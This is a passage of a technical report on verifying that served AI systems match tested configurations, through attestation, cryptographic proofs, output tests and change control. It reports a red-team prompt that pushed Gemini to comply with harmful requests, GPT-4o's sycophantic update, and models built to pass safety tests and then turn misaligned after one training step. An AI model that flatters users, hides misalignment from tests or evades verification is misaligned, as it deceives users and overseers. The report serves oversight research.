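For a physical audit, an outsider needs a precise label for the model the developer tested and another for the model being served. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, which reviews documentation from seven developers and six hosting companies, includes both labels in its chain-of-custody criterion. The criterion also requires a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to new tests or narrow the developer's earlier safety claims. None of the 13 companies met the full criterion in its public documents.

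The review also includes four small experiments on deployed systems:

- One looked at *safety redirection*, in which a system steers the user away from a harmful request without openly refusing it. A test that counts only refusals would misjudge such answers.
- Another compared endpoints that serve DeepSeek V3, an openly available model, and found that behaviour varied between them.
- A third found that the behaviour of a single deployment varied with the language of the request.
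- The last repeated its prompts over 30 days, with settings meant to remove randomness, to look for changes over time.

Not all of these results suggest a change in configuration. A model can easily behave differently in Swahili and English with the same components, because it learned from much less Swahili text. The DeepSeek result is closer to what a physical audit is meant to detect, but the hosts might have differed in precision, prompts, filters or software. Outsiders can't tell which, because no public record links any of the endpoints to a tested version.

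The version label that comes back with an answer doesn't solve this, because the company that serves the model writes it. The hosting company Replicate does better by identifying each deployed version with a content hash and keeping old versions available, so an evaluator who notes the hash can return to the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other companies they examined. They also found that the terms of service at six of nine developers restrict benchmarking, or restrict competing uses in language broad enough to cover it, which may discourage outsiders from checking.

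The June 2026 experiment with gemini-3.1-pro-preview shows how much an outsider can learn. It found 57% harmful compliance through OpenRouter and 12% through Google's own interface. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the experimenter's system prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible, even with harmful requests, and labelled the conversations as training data. But the prompt was the same on both routes, so it can't alone explain the gap.

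The experimenter then ruled out some possible causes. When both requests in each pair went through OpenRouter, the model complied at about the same rate in both sets, so the method wasn't creating a difference. Switching off Google's adjustable content filter also made almost no difference. Most of the gap came from moderately serious requests, such as those about fraud or hacking. By an automatic count, the model complied with 55 of 85 such requests through OpenRouter and 5 of 85 through Google. For the 14 most dangerous requests, the counts were 2 through OpenRouter and 1 through Google.

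Results also changed over time, although OpenRouter reported the same dated version throughout. Over twelve days, the automatic count of harmful answers out of 100 was 57, 57, 35, 39 and then 19. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a fall from 57 to 19, but the later figures come from one run each, so the exact path is uncertain. One possible explanation is that OpenRouter changed how it divided traffic between the systems behind it.

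OpenRouter labels two of those systems as Google Vertex and Google AI Studio. When the experimenter fixed the route to each in turn, the Vertex route complied with 27 requests and the AI Studio route with 2, although both reported the same version. The labels are OpenRouter's own, so they don't prove that Google runs two different configurations. On the AI Studio route, the model sometimes justified a refusal by quoting a numbered rule that was not in the experimenter's prompt. The model may have made the rule up, or it may have come from a hidden instruction, which could explain the difference. Someone with access to a server on that route could find out by reading the complete prompt.

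### Voting machines and slot machines

Election officials have to check that a county's voting machines run the software that a laboratory certified. In the United States, the process begins with a *trusted build*. According to the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), the laboratory examines the source code and builds the program from it. It then installs the program on the voting hardware, computes a signature for every file, and tests that configuration. The reference signatures and the test results therefore come from the same installation.

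The EAC gives states the reference hashes, which training slides from the Texas Secretary of State call "golden hashes". Officials compare them with the hashes of the software on their own machines. Under a federal requirement published by NIST, the check must also show that *only* certified software is present, and the manufacturer must provide a way to list every installed file. A machine with an unapproved program therefore fails even if all the certified files match. An AI audit needs the same rule to catch an additional filter or a hidden instruction.

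These checks have found problems in voting machines. The news site WhoWhatWhy reports that the manufacturer ES&S installed updates on some of its ExpressVote touchscreen machines using an uncertified USB-stick method. The installed software did not match the certified version and failed the hash check. Texas examiners discovered the method, and an investigation followed.

But the check can be badly designed. EAC's *What is hash validation and why should election officials care?* compares hash validation to having a trusted mechanic inspect a used car instead of relying on the salesman. Princeton CITP's *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing* describes a vendor that insisted on running the check itself and would void the warranty if the customer ran it. The check also compared the software with what the vendor had first installed, not with the authorised reference, so a machine that was wrong from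 the start would pass every time. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it took its reference hashes from the first server it set up. According to the Princeton article, the EAC certified voting systems without testing whether the checking software worked.

Newer designs avoid some of this. Under VotingWorks' *Signed Hash Validation*, a voting machine signs its software hash and the current time with a secret key in a security chip, then displays the result as a code that anyone can scan. Because the code includes the time, whoever scans it can tell if the result is old.

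Gambling regulators use similar methods for slot machines. A laboratory tests a version of a game, the regulator approves it, and inspectors can compare the software on the casino floor with the approved copy. In the best-known failure, Ronald Harris, a programmer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board whose job was to find flaws in game software, rigged some slot machines in the early 1990s to pay out when a player inserted coins in a certain sequence. His case is a good reason to have different people keep the reference copies and carry out the inspections.

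Inspectors in both fields have an easier job than an AI auditor. They can open a voting machine or slot machine and find a complete set of files inside. The software changes rarely, and a new version normally needs approval before anyone can use it. The authorities also have a legal right to inspect the machine, and they have a reference copy of the software that didn't come from the operator. Heron's behaviour, by contrast, depends on several machines, some of which belong to other companies, and its system prompt may change any day.

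AI developers can check thousands of servers over a network in minutes, while election officials often have to visit each machine. As with voting systems, an outside laboratory could hold the hashes of Heron's model files, which change only a few times a year, and compare them with the files on the running servers. It couldn't certify a new system prompt every day, so for prompts, filters and routing rules it would have to rely on automatic checks and inspect a sample afterwards.

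## Independent checks by secure hardware, cryptography and output tests

The hashes that Heron 2's auditors read came from the developer's software. Customers, regulators and foreign governments may want evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. They can get it from hardware that signs a record of what it has loaded, from a mathematical proof, from repeating part of the calculation, or from testing the model's answers.

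Although a model's answers are the easiest evidence to collect, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that judging a model from its output alone is unreliable, even if the responses are high-quality.

### What secure hardware measures and signs

A *trusted execution environment*, or *enclave*, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates and encrypts. In principle, the company that runs the machine can't read or change what is inside. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, called the *measurement*. The chip signs the measurement with its own secret key to produce an *attestation*. Anyone can use the chip maker's certificates to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

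Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks for whoever receives an attestation:

1. The signature is valid under the chip maker's certificates.
2. The measurement matches a reference manifest that the verifier trusts.
3. The attestation contains the *nonce*, a random number that the verifier has just sent.

The nonce prevents a developer from replaying an attestation that it made last month, when the server was still running the approved software.

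The second check is only as reliable as the reference measurement. If the developer publishes its serving code, outsiders can build the program and compute the expected measurement. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes services that also keep their attestations and code changes in public logs, so an auditor can check later what ran on a given day. If the code is secret, a match proves only that the server runs the code the developer registered, and someone still has to inspect that code in confidence.

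Large models run on GPUs, so the attestation has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which an Intel processor signs a measurement of the virtual machine and the NVIDIA GPU supplies its own report. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after the whole chain of signatures has been verified. The hardware also encrypts the links between GPUs, so a model can be spread over several of them.

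Model weights usually arrive after launch, so a measurement taken at launch doesn't cover them. The measured software therefore has to hash the weights as they load and include that hash in a signed statement. *EnclaveX* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for applications. The hardware attests to the operating system, and a module inside the operating system measures the machine-learning program while it runs.

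Developers can extend this to other rows of the manifest. Bicakci cites a Microsoft Azure service whose public policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the inference software and the system prompt. The attestation would not cover an output filter or a router on an ordinary machine.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to connect a safety test to a later answer. The developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. Both sides therefore send their files to an enclave that neither can look inside. The protocol has three stages, and the first is optional:

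1. **Preparation.** The enclave starts from a published software image, creates a pair of encryption keys and attests to both the image and the public key. The developer checks the attestation and uses the key to send its model in encrypted form. The enclave compresses the model, hashes both versions, and publishes a signed statement that connects the two hashes. It returns the compressed model to the developer, still encrypted.
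2. **Audit.** A fresh enclave attests in the same way. The developer sends the model, and the auditor sends the test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the code from interfering with anything else, and produces one overall result. It signs a statement that connects the hash of the model and the hash of the test to that result, and publishes it in a public log.
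3. **Use.** A third enclave downloads the earlier statements and includes them in its own attestation. The developer loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the hash is wrong. A user then sends an encrypted prompt and gets back the answer with a signed statement connecting the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The statements from the audit and the user's session both include the model's hash. If Heron scored 94% in an audit and the hashes match, the user knows the answer came from the weights that got that score. The user doesn't have to trust the developer's release records, or see the weights or the test questions.

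The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model outside the enclave, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge score |
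|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores, 4-bit | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four processor cores, 4-bit | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no enclave, 16-bit | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues give the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by their measurements that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. Speed is an even bigger problem, because a 400-token answer would take more than three and a half minutes.

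Most of this overhead comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a production version on GPUs with enclave support to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. They also wrote that a single model could not yet run across several such GPUs, but NVIDIA's newer hardware removes this limit.

### What an audit of a compressed model leaves unproved

The preparation stage exists because the enclave may be too small for the full model. The developer can have a compressed version audited, then serve the full model and cite the signed statement that links the two. Schnabl and colleagues describe this as convincing others that the audit of the compressed model is "a valid approximation".

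The statement proves that one model came from the other, but not that they behave alike. In the prototype, the two versions differed by 7.5 percentage points on general knowledge, though the GPU version also had a different context size. Their failure rates on toxic requests were much closer, at 2.4% and 2.6%, or about 12 and 13 bad answers out of 500. But similar totals don't show that both versions failed on the same requests, and 500 prompts give little information about rare failures.

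A functional auditor would probably treat this as a known difference between the as-tested and as-deployed configurations. The developer could run some of the same tests on the full model, or serve the compressed version to users. Serving the compressed version is simpler if it is good enough to sell.

The prompts can differ as well. The summarising benchmark's system prompt told the model that it was a professional summariser, while Heron's users would get Heron's own prompt. The protocol would correctly link the tested weights to the deployed ones, but the audit result would still describe a different system from the one users get, unless the enclave measured the system prompt during both the benchmark and deployment.

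Bicakci writes that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision". It also wouldn't have caught the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, because the affected servers were running the code Anthropic had approved.

### How far to trust the hardware

Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip maker and, partly, in whoever has physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that enclaves aren't designed to resist physical attacks, so a verifier has to judge the security of the machine's location separately. Schnabl and colleagues are more optimistic and rely on memory encryption to keep physical attackers out. The cautious view seems better for auditing a developer, who may own the building where the machine is kept.

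*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that countries run the same code and weights in an enclave during evaluation and deployment. The paper warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. This risk is lower for a company checking its supplier.

The parties can manage some of this risk. The measurement covers the firmware and the enclave's software, so when researchers find a flaw, verifiers can refuse attestations from the flawed version. The parties can also repeat an audit on hardware from several makers and choose which attestation to trust. Using several makers makes the result harder to fake, but it also makes the weights easier to steal, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

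Companies already sell inference in enclaves, mainly to keep customers' prompts private. Miller names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, and reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was testing private inference. The customer's prompt stays encrypted until it reaches the protected machine, so a reseller that forwards it can't read it.

### Why honest computers disagree

A verifier with the weights could run the prompt again and compare the answers, but they often differ even when everyone is honest, because computers round as they calculate and the result depends on the order of the steps.

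Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers at a time, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and how many other users' requests it is processing together.

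The differences are tiny but, like the rounding in quantisation, they can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and so change the rest of the answer. Two honest servers can therefore give different answers with the same weights, prompt and settings, and an exact comparison would wrongly flag one of them as cheating.

Engineers can keep the calculations in the same order every time. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that gives the same output regardless of batch size, but it reduced throughput by about 20%. DeepSeek reports much smaller losses for its own version. Other verification methods either use integer arithmetic, which always gives the same result, or accept a small error.

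### Cryptographic proofs of inference

To use a cryptographic proof, the developer first publishes a *commitment* to its weights, which is a short value that, like a hash, fixes them. For each answer, the developer then generates a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the prompt. The verifier can check the proof without the weights or special hardware.

Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, $A$ and $B$, gives $C$. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes a billion steps. The verifier can instead choose a random list of 1,000 numbers, $r$, and check whether

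$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This takes about three million steps. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near two billion, a wrong $C$ has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. Proof systems for language models extend this idea to every layer and don't require the verifier to see the matrices.

Producing the proof is the expensive part. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (weights). Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models. One is FlashProve, from Anthropic and outside cryptographers. The other is Sable, which Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes and compares with FlashProve:

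| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 32 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-32B) | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 texts |
| Longest text measured | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.8 MB per request |
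| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers | Every token of the reply, how the model chose it, and where the reply stopped | By default, one token |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as its own serving software takes to compute it. At public GPU prices, that adds about 6.4 cents to a 4,096-token request. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve's proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times what ordinary serving software needs to read the same text. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. The comparisons use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is more efficient.

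A developer wouldn't have to prove every answer. If it committed to its answers first and an auditor then picked one in a thousand to be proved, Sable's average cost per request would be less than a hundredth of a cent. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model. Sable therefore suits openly available models, whose commitment anyone can recompute from the published files.

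FlashProve hides the weights but proves less about each reply. Its default proof covers only the most likely next token after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. It doesn't check random sampling. If the developer cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply.

Both systems prove a whole-number version of the model, which is the larger problem for a configuration audit. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the ordinary 16-bit model about the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of texts. FlashProve's version disagrees with the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Quality suffers less than these figures suggest. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But to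 prove the identity of the model people use, a developer would have to serve the whole-number version to its users and run its safety tests on that version too.

Song's system, FlashProve-Next, avoids this by working with the ordinary calculation. While the model serves users, the software records intermediate values. The developer commits to the record, and a public formula turns the commitment into a random choice of steps to prove. Each step must be correct to within a set rounding error. Every check starts from the recorded inputs, so errors don't build up. In tests on five models, the method rejected none of about 3.8 million honest blocks and rows of calculations.

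The developer could try to cheat by making new commitments until the formula picked only honest steps. If half the work is wrong, the chance that $k$ samples all miss it is $2^{-k}$. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts and wants the total chance of success to be at most $2^{-40}$, which takes about 104 samples. The system draws 105 from each of three groups, or 315 in all.

By default, however, a developer could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song accepts this because the likely ways to save money, such as sending requests to a cheaper model, affect nearly every step. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples and makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. The system prompt and sampling rule are part of the commitment, so changing the system prompt makes the check fail outright.

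FlashProve-Next is less mature than the other two. A proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time, in a mode with a weaker guarantee than the one above.

### Recomputing a sample

Repeating part of the calculation takes much less computation than proving it correct. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for checking fine-tuning and inference. It divides a model into blocks of a few layers each. The developer saves the values that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer later picks a block, and an enclave loads it, repeats its calculation and compares the result with the saved values. The weights stay secret, and the enclave never has to hold the whole model.

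The customer must receive the hashes before choosing which blocks to check, because a developer who knew the choice could be honest about only those blocks. If 100 blocks out of 1,000 are wrong and the customer checks 10 at random, the chance of catching at least one is about 65%. If only one block is wrong, the chance drops to 1%. Replacing the whole model changes every block, so a single check should be enough to detect it.

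Jin and colleagues measured the overhead mainly for fine-tuning, where record-keeping slowed a 14-billion-parameter model by 11% to 28%. Checking one block in the enclave took 30 seconds to two minutes. For inference in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, even honest runs produced rounding errors too large for a meaningful check, since a falsified result could fall within the same tolerance. Switching to 32-bit numbers made the errors thousands of times smaller, but many developers serve models at 16 bits or fewer to save money.

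A verifier who has the weights does not need the enclave. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) makes compact hashes of a model's intermediate values. Unlike SHA-256 hashes, these stay similar when the values are similar, so the verifier can repeat the calculation and accept a near match. Song points out that methods like this also require the full prompt and the random seed that the server used. An ordinary customer of a closed model has none of these, but a regulator or a testing laboratory might.

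*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster spot check for customers without the weights. The developer commits to the whole calculation and reveals the values and weights along one path through the network. On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the customer's check took about 12 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to generate a proof with zkLLM. Each check covers only a small part of the calculation, so it provides weaker evidence than a full proof.

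Governments that don't trust each other would need more protection. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording a data centre's network traffic and committing to the records. Inspectors would then rerun random samples on computers with no outside connection. David (in Somerville), a blogger who disclaims expertise, judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that technical tools for verifying a treaty aren't ready to deploy.

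### Tests that use only the answers

Anyone with an account can compare a model's answers with those of a reference copy. For an openly available model, the auditor can run the published weights as the reference. For a closed model, outsiders usually have to compare answers from two access routes or two dates, as in the June 2026 experiment with Gemini, and can't tell which set matches the tested version.

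A *two-sample test* starts from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that there is no difference. Here it means that, for every prompt $x$ in the test, the reference and the service give each possible answer $y$ with the same probability:

$$H_0: P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{service}}(y \mid x)$$

The auditor sends each prompt to both systems several times. A program scores how similar the answers are within each system and between the two, and computes

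$$D = S_{\text{ref,ref}} + S_{\text{service,service}} - 2\,S_{\text{ref,service}}$$

where each $S$ is an average similarity. Suppose the reference refuses a certain request 80% of the time and the service 70%, and the similarity is 1 if two answers are both refusals or both not, and 0 otherwise. The averages are then 0.68, 0.58 and 0.62, so $D$ is 0.02. If the two systems behaved identically, $D$ would be zero apart from chance.

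To judge whether chance could explain the result, the program shuffles the labels that show which system gave each answer, computes $D$ again, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a $D$ at least as large as the real one, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. About 5% of tests on honest hosts will raise a false alarm. An auditor who checks 30 honest hosts a week should expect one or two false alarms each time, so it makes sense to repeat a test before accusing anyone.

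The number of answers needed depends heavily on the size of the change. The figures below are for a simple comparison of refusal rates, assuming independent answers and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The reference copy of Heron 2 refuses 80% of a set of harmful requests.

| Refusal rate through the service | Answers needed from each system for an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detection with 100 answers from each |
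|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79 | 89% |
| 70% | 291 | 38% |
| 75% | 1,091 | 14% |
| 79% | 25,580 | 5% |

With 100 answers from each system, the test is no more likely to detect a one-point change than to raise a false alarm when nothing has changed. Comparing whole answers can reveal differences that don't show up in a refusal rate, such as a change in style or vocabulary. But passing any of these tests means only that the auditor found no difference on the prompts used. Camargo notes that a service could behave normally on most subjects while steering its answers on a few. A test would miss this unless its prompts included those subjects.

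A *fingerprint* is a stored record of how a model answers a fixed set of prompts. It's useful when the auditor can't keep the reference model running, and for detecting changes in a service. It can show that the service matches the tested version only if the auditor took it from that version. A fingerprint taken from the live service after release shows only whether the service has changed since then.

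Developers of open-weight models have a particular interest in these tests because a careless host can damage the model's reputation. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, publishes a vendor verifier that sends the same requests to outside hosts and to Moonshot's own service. It compares when the model uses a tool and whether its instructions to the tool have the required format. Badly formatted instructions are easy to count, and the formula for sampling servers also gives the number of requests an auditor needs to find one. The verifier is a good check on whether a host's service works properly, but two different configurations could both pass.

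Output tests can detect a difference without identifying its cause. Camargo proved that new weights and adjusted token scores can produce exactly the same answers, so collecting more answers can't always show which change was made. Response times, token probabilities and controlled experiments may narrow the possibilities. To identify the component that changed, the auditor needs inside access, an attestation or a trusted copy to run.

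The difference may also be harmless. Two honest hosts with different chips round numbers differently, so the null hypothesis is rarely exactly true, and a test with enough samples will reject it. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance how big a difference matters.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it can establish | What the verifier must trust | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
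|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave attestation | A genuine protected machine loaded particular code, weights and any other files it measured | The chip maker, the physical security of the site and the reference manifest | About 48 times GPU cost in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype; they expect about 5 times with GPU support | On sale for private inference; linking it to audit results is at the prototype stage |
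| Full cryptographic proof | A whole-number version of the committed model produced the tokens that the proof covers | The mathematics and the checking program | 41 to 50 times the computation for Sable; 71 to 93 times for FlashProve | Working prototypes |
| Sampled proof of ordinary inference | Errors and broken sampling rules stay below a set share | The mathematics, the checking program and the rounding limits | 450 seconds of GPU time for a 0.6-billion-parameter model | Early prototype |
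| Recomputing blocks in an enclave | The sampled blocks match the committed model, within a tolerance | The chip maker, and that the developer couldn't predict the sample | 11% to 28% extra time when fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model | Prototype; unreliable for 16-bit inference |
| Rerunning answers with the weights | The recorded calculation is close to what the reference weights give | The reference weights, the recorded prompt and the tolerance | About one extra inference for each answer checked | Practical for open models; closed ones require access |
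| Output tests | The answers differ, or show no detectable difference, on the chosen prompts | The reference, and that the service treats test requests like any others | Dozens to tens of thousands of requests | Usable now |

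## Classifying changes and deciding what to retest

All these methods can reveal that a served system has changed. Someone still has to decide how much of the old safety evidence applies to the new version, ideally before making the change. Heron 2's developer might make dozens of changes a month. If it had to repeat every safety test for each one, it would probably rush the tests.

### Class I and Class II changes

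Defence engineers sort proposed changes into two classes. A *Class I* change affects something the buyer has approved or depends on, such as performance, safety or compatibility with other equipment, so the buyer must approve it. Any other change is *Class II*, and the contractor can usually approve it. The government's local representative typically checks only that the contractor chose the right class. Industry standards call the two classes major and minor.

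A change's class can depend on things outside the part being changed. The Department of Defense handbook gives the example of an electronic circuit card whose design the contractor controls. Redesigning the card is not a Class I change by itself, but it becomes one if the government then has to alter its test equipment.

To make a Class I change, the contractor normally submits an *engineering change proposal*. The proposal describes the change and the reasons for it, the documents and units it affects, its cost, and the tests that will verify it. A *configuration control board* reviews it. The board's members come from fields such as engineering, logistics, training and contracting. Each must state a position, but the programme manager who chairs the board makes the decision. If the need is urgent, the contractor can send a short message at once and the formal proposal within 30 days.

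The line between major and minor changes has moved over time. EIA-649-1, the contract standard of 2014, used the term "major change" without defining it. The Space and Missile Systems Center, an Air Force buying office, defined it in *Tailoring of EIA-649-1* (2015). That document lists more than twenty effects that make a change major, including any effect on performance, operator training or the need to requalify the item. It limits minor changes to administrative or documentation corrections, so almost any change to a working product is major. This strict definition suits language models because it's hard to predict which changes will affect their behaviour.

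### Approval and retesting are separate decisions

The class determines who approves a change, but the contractor retests only what the proposal specifies. So a developer can classify many changes as Class I without having to repeat all its tests or hold a new functional audit for each.

When a change adds a new item to an existing system, the guidance in the Department of Defense handbook calls for testing the new item and normally retesting some of the older parts with it installed. If the developer added a new output filter to Heron 2, it would test the filter alone, then the whole assistant with the filter running. The second test might show that the filter cuts off safe answers halfway through.

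The weakness of this rule is that the person who wants the change also drafts the list of tests. The board can check the list by using the matrix from the functional audit to find every safety claim whose evidence came from a configuration containing the old version of the changed part, then asking why each claim still holds.

### A classification for model changes

Heron's developer could set up a similar board, with members responsible for safety testing, filters, inference software and the product, and a chair with authority to stop a release. A change would be Class I if it could plausibly affect a safety claim. The team that owns a part could approve Class II changes to it, but someone outside the team would check the classification.

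| Change to Heron 2 | Proposed class | Evidence it invalidates | Retest needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pretraining | I | Nearly all results from the old model, and the evidence that the filters work on its answers | Every test, and a new functional audit |
| Further post-training | I | Results on refusals, honesty and other behaviour; ability scores may now be too low | All behaviour tests, filter tests on the new answers, and a short set of ability tests, followed by the full set if scores rise |
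| Quantisation | I | Results close to a threshold, and rates of rare failures | The same prompts on the original and compressed weights, including long conversations |
| System prompt edit | I if it affects safety instructions, tools or the model's general manner; otherwise II | Rates of misbehaviour measured with the old prompt | Harmful requests, plus tests of whatever the edit is meant to change |
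| Filter change | I | Claims that the filters prevent misuse | Attempts to evade the filter, and a count of harmless requests it blocks |
| New tool | I | Claims that the model lacks an ability, if the tests didn't include the tool | Ability tests with the tool, and tests with malicious content in what the tool returns |
| Longer reasoning budget | I if it exceeds the tested range; otherwise II | Ability scores measured with less reasoning | Ability tests at the new maximum, and a sample of behaviour tests |

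Connecting a tool to an old model could move it past a capability threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), even though the weights stay the same. The framework sets its highest threshold for hacking partly by what a "tool-augmented model" can do, and one of its thresholds for biological weapons covers a model connected to laboratory equipment.

A longer reasoning budget lets the model produce more intermediate text before it answers, which often helps it solve harder problems. For the preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported a curve of results at different levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score. If a new budget falls within such a curve, the developer can read off the expected ability and may not need another test, but a budget beyond the end of the curve requires new data.

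Even making a filter stricter is a Class I change. If flagged requests go to an older model, as they usually do with Claude Fable, a stricter filter sends more requests to that model, and the filter's owners may never have tested how that model answers them.

Undoing a change is safe if everything else also goes back to its earlier state, because the developer has already tested that combination. If the team restores last month's weights but keeps this month's system prompt, the new combination may be untested.

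Some filter changes can't wait for board review. Anthropic's safeguard plans from October 2024, kept on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), include retraining filters quickly when someone finds a new way around them. If no fix is ready, the company can adjust the model's prompt in the meantime. The defence rule for urgent changes fits these cases well. The team could act at once, record what it did, and submit the full proposal with test results within a fixed number of days.

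### A routine update that passed its tests

People using the table have to judge which changes could matter, and they sometimes judge badly. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it. Users soon noticed that the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. It also praised bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI edited the system prompt on April 27 as a quick remedy. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

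On May 2, 2025, OpenAI explained that the update had done well in its standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers had felt the model's manner was slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, so it weighed those impressions against the good results and chose to release the update.

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. A proposal that covers several changes should therefore include tests of the combination.

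Under the scheme above, this further post-training would have been a Class I change and required every behaviour test. But those tests would have missed the problem, because no test for the relevant behaviour existed. A board might have helped if it had treated the testers' unease as a reason to investigate. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let such concerns block a release, even when the metrics looked good.

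### What tests before an update can't show

*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proves that *black-box* tests, which examine only a model's answers, can't guarantee that the model will stay well behaved after a small further round of training. For any set of such tests, there can be two models that give the same answers now but behave very differently after the same harmless update.

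The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. A miniature example has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and multiplies its input by both:

$$y = v \cdot u \cdot x$$

Suppose one model has $u = 1$ and $v = 1$, and another has $u = 100$ and $v = 0.01$. Both return exactly the number they receive, so no test of their answers can distinguish them.

We now train each model for one step on the input 1, with a signal that its answer should be a little lower. The step changes each weight in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the answer, so $u$ changes in proportion to $v$, and $v$ in proportion to $u$. With a step size of 0.01, both weights in the first model fall to 0.99, and its answer falls from 1 to 0.98. In the second model, $u$ hardly changes but $v$ falls from 0.01 to −0.99, so the answer falls from 1 to about −99.

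The proof applies the same idea to large matrices. It multiplies one layer of the model by a matrix and the next layer by the inverse of that matrix, so the two cancel out until someone trains the model again. Large models have so many weights that they leave a lot of room to hide unwanted behaviour this way.

The researchers also built language models that passed standard tests for privacy, resistance to harmful requests, and honesty, but became severely misaligned after one harmless training step. Larger models could hide more of this behaviour.

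These models were fragile because the researchers had deliberately trained them to be. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* doesn't claim that ordinary training produces such models, and leaves open how common the problem is. Even so, a previous version's good test results don't justify skipping the retest after further post-training. The result matters most when the developer has reason to distrust whoever trained the model, for example after downloading the weights from a stranger.

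### Filters that depend on the old model

Some safety filters use the numbers inside the model instead of the text. As the model processes a sentence, it produces an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents the sentence. A small program can learn to recognise toxic content from these lists. This takes little extra compute because the large model has already produced the embedding, but the filter depends on the model continuing to represent text in the same way.

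Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested how much change such a filter can tolerate. They used two small Qwen models to embed 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and trained simple classifiers on the embeddings. Then, without retraining the classifiers, they added noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update.

The classifiers started at 85% to 90% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. They lost less than 5% at noise settings below 0.01, but were close to guessing above 0.02. Their average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and they made 72% of their mistakes with high confidence. An engineer who watched only the confidence figures might not notice that the classifiers had stopped working.

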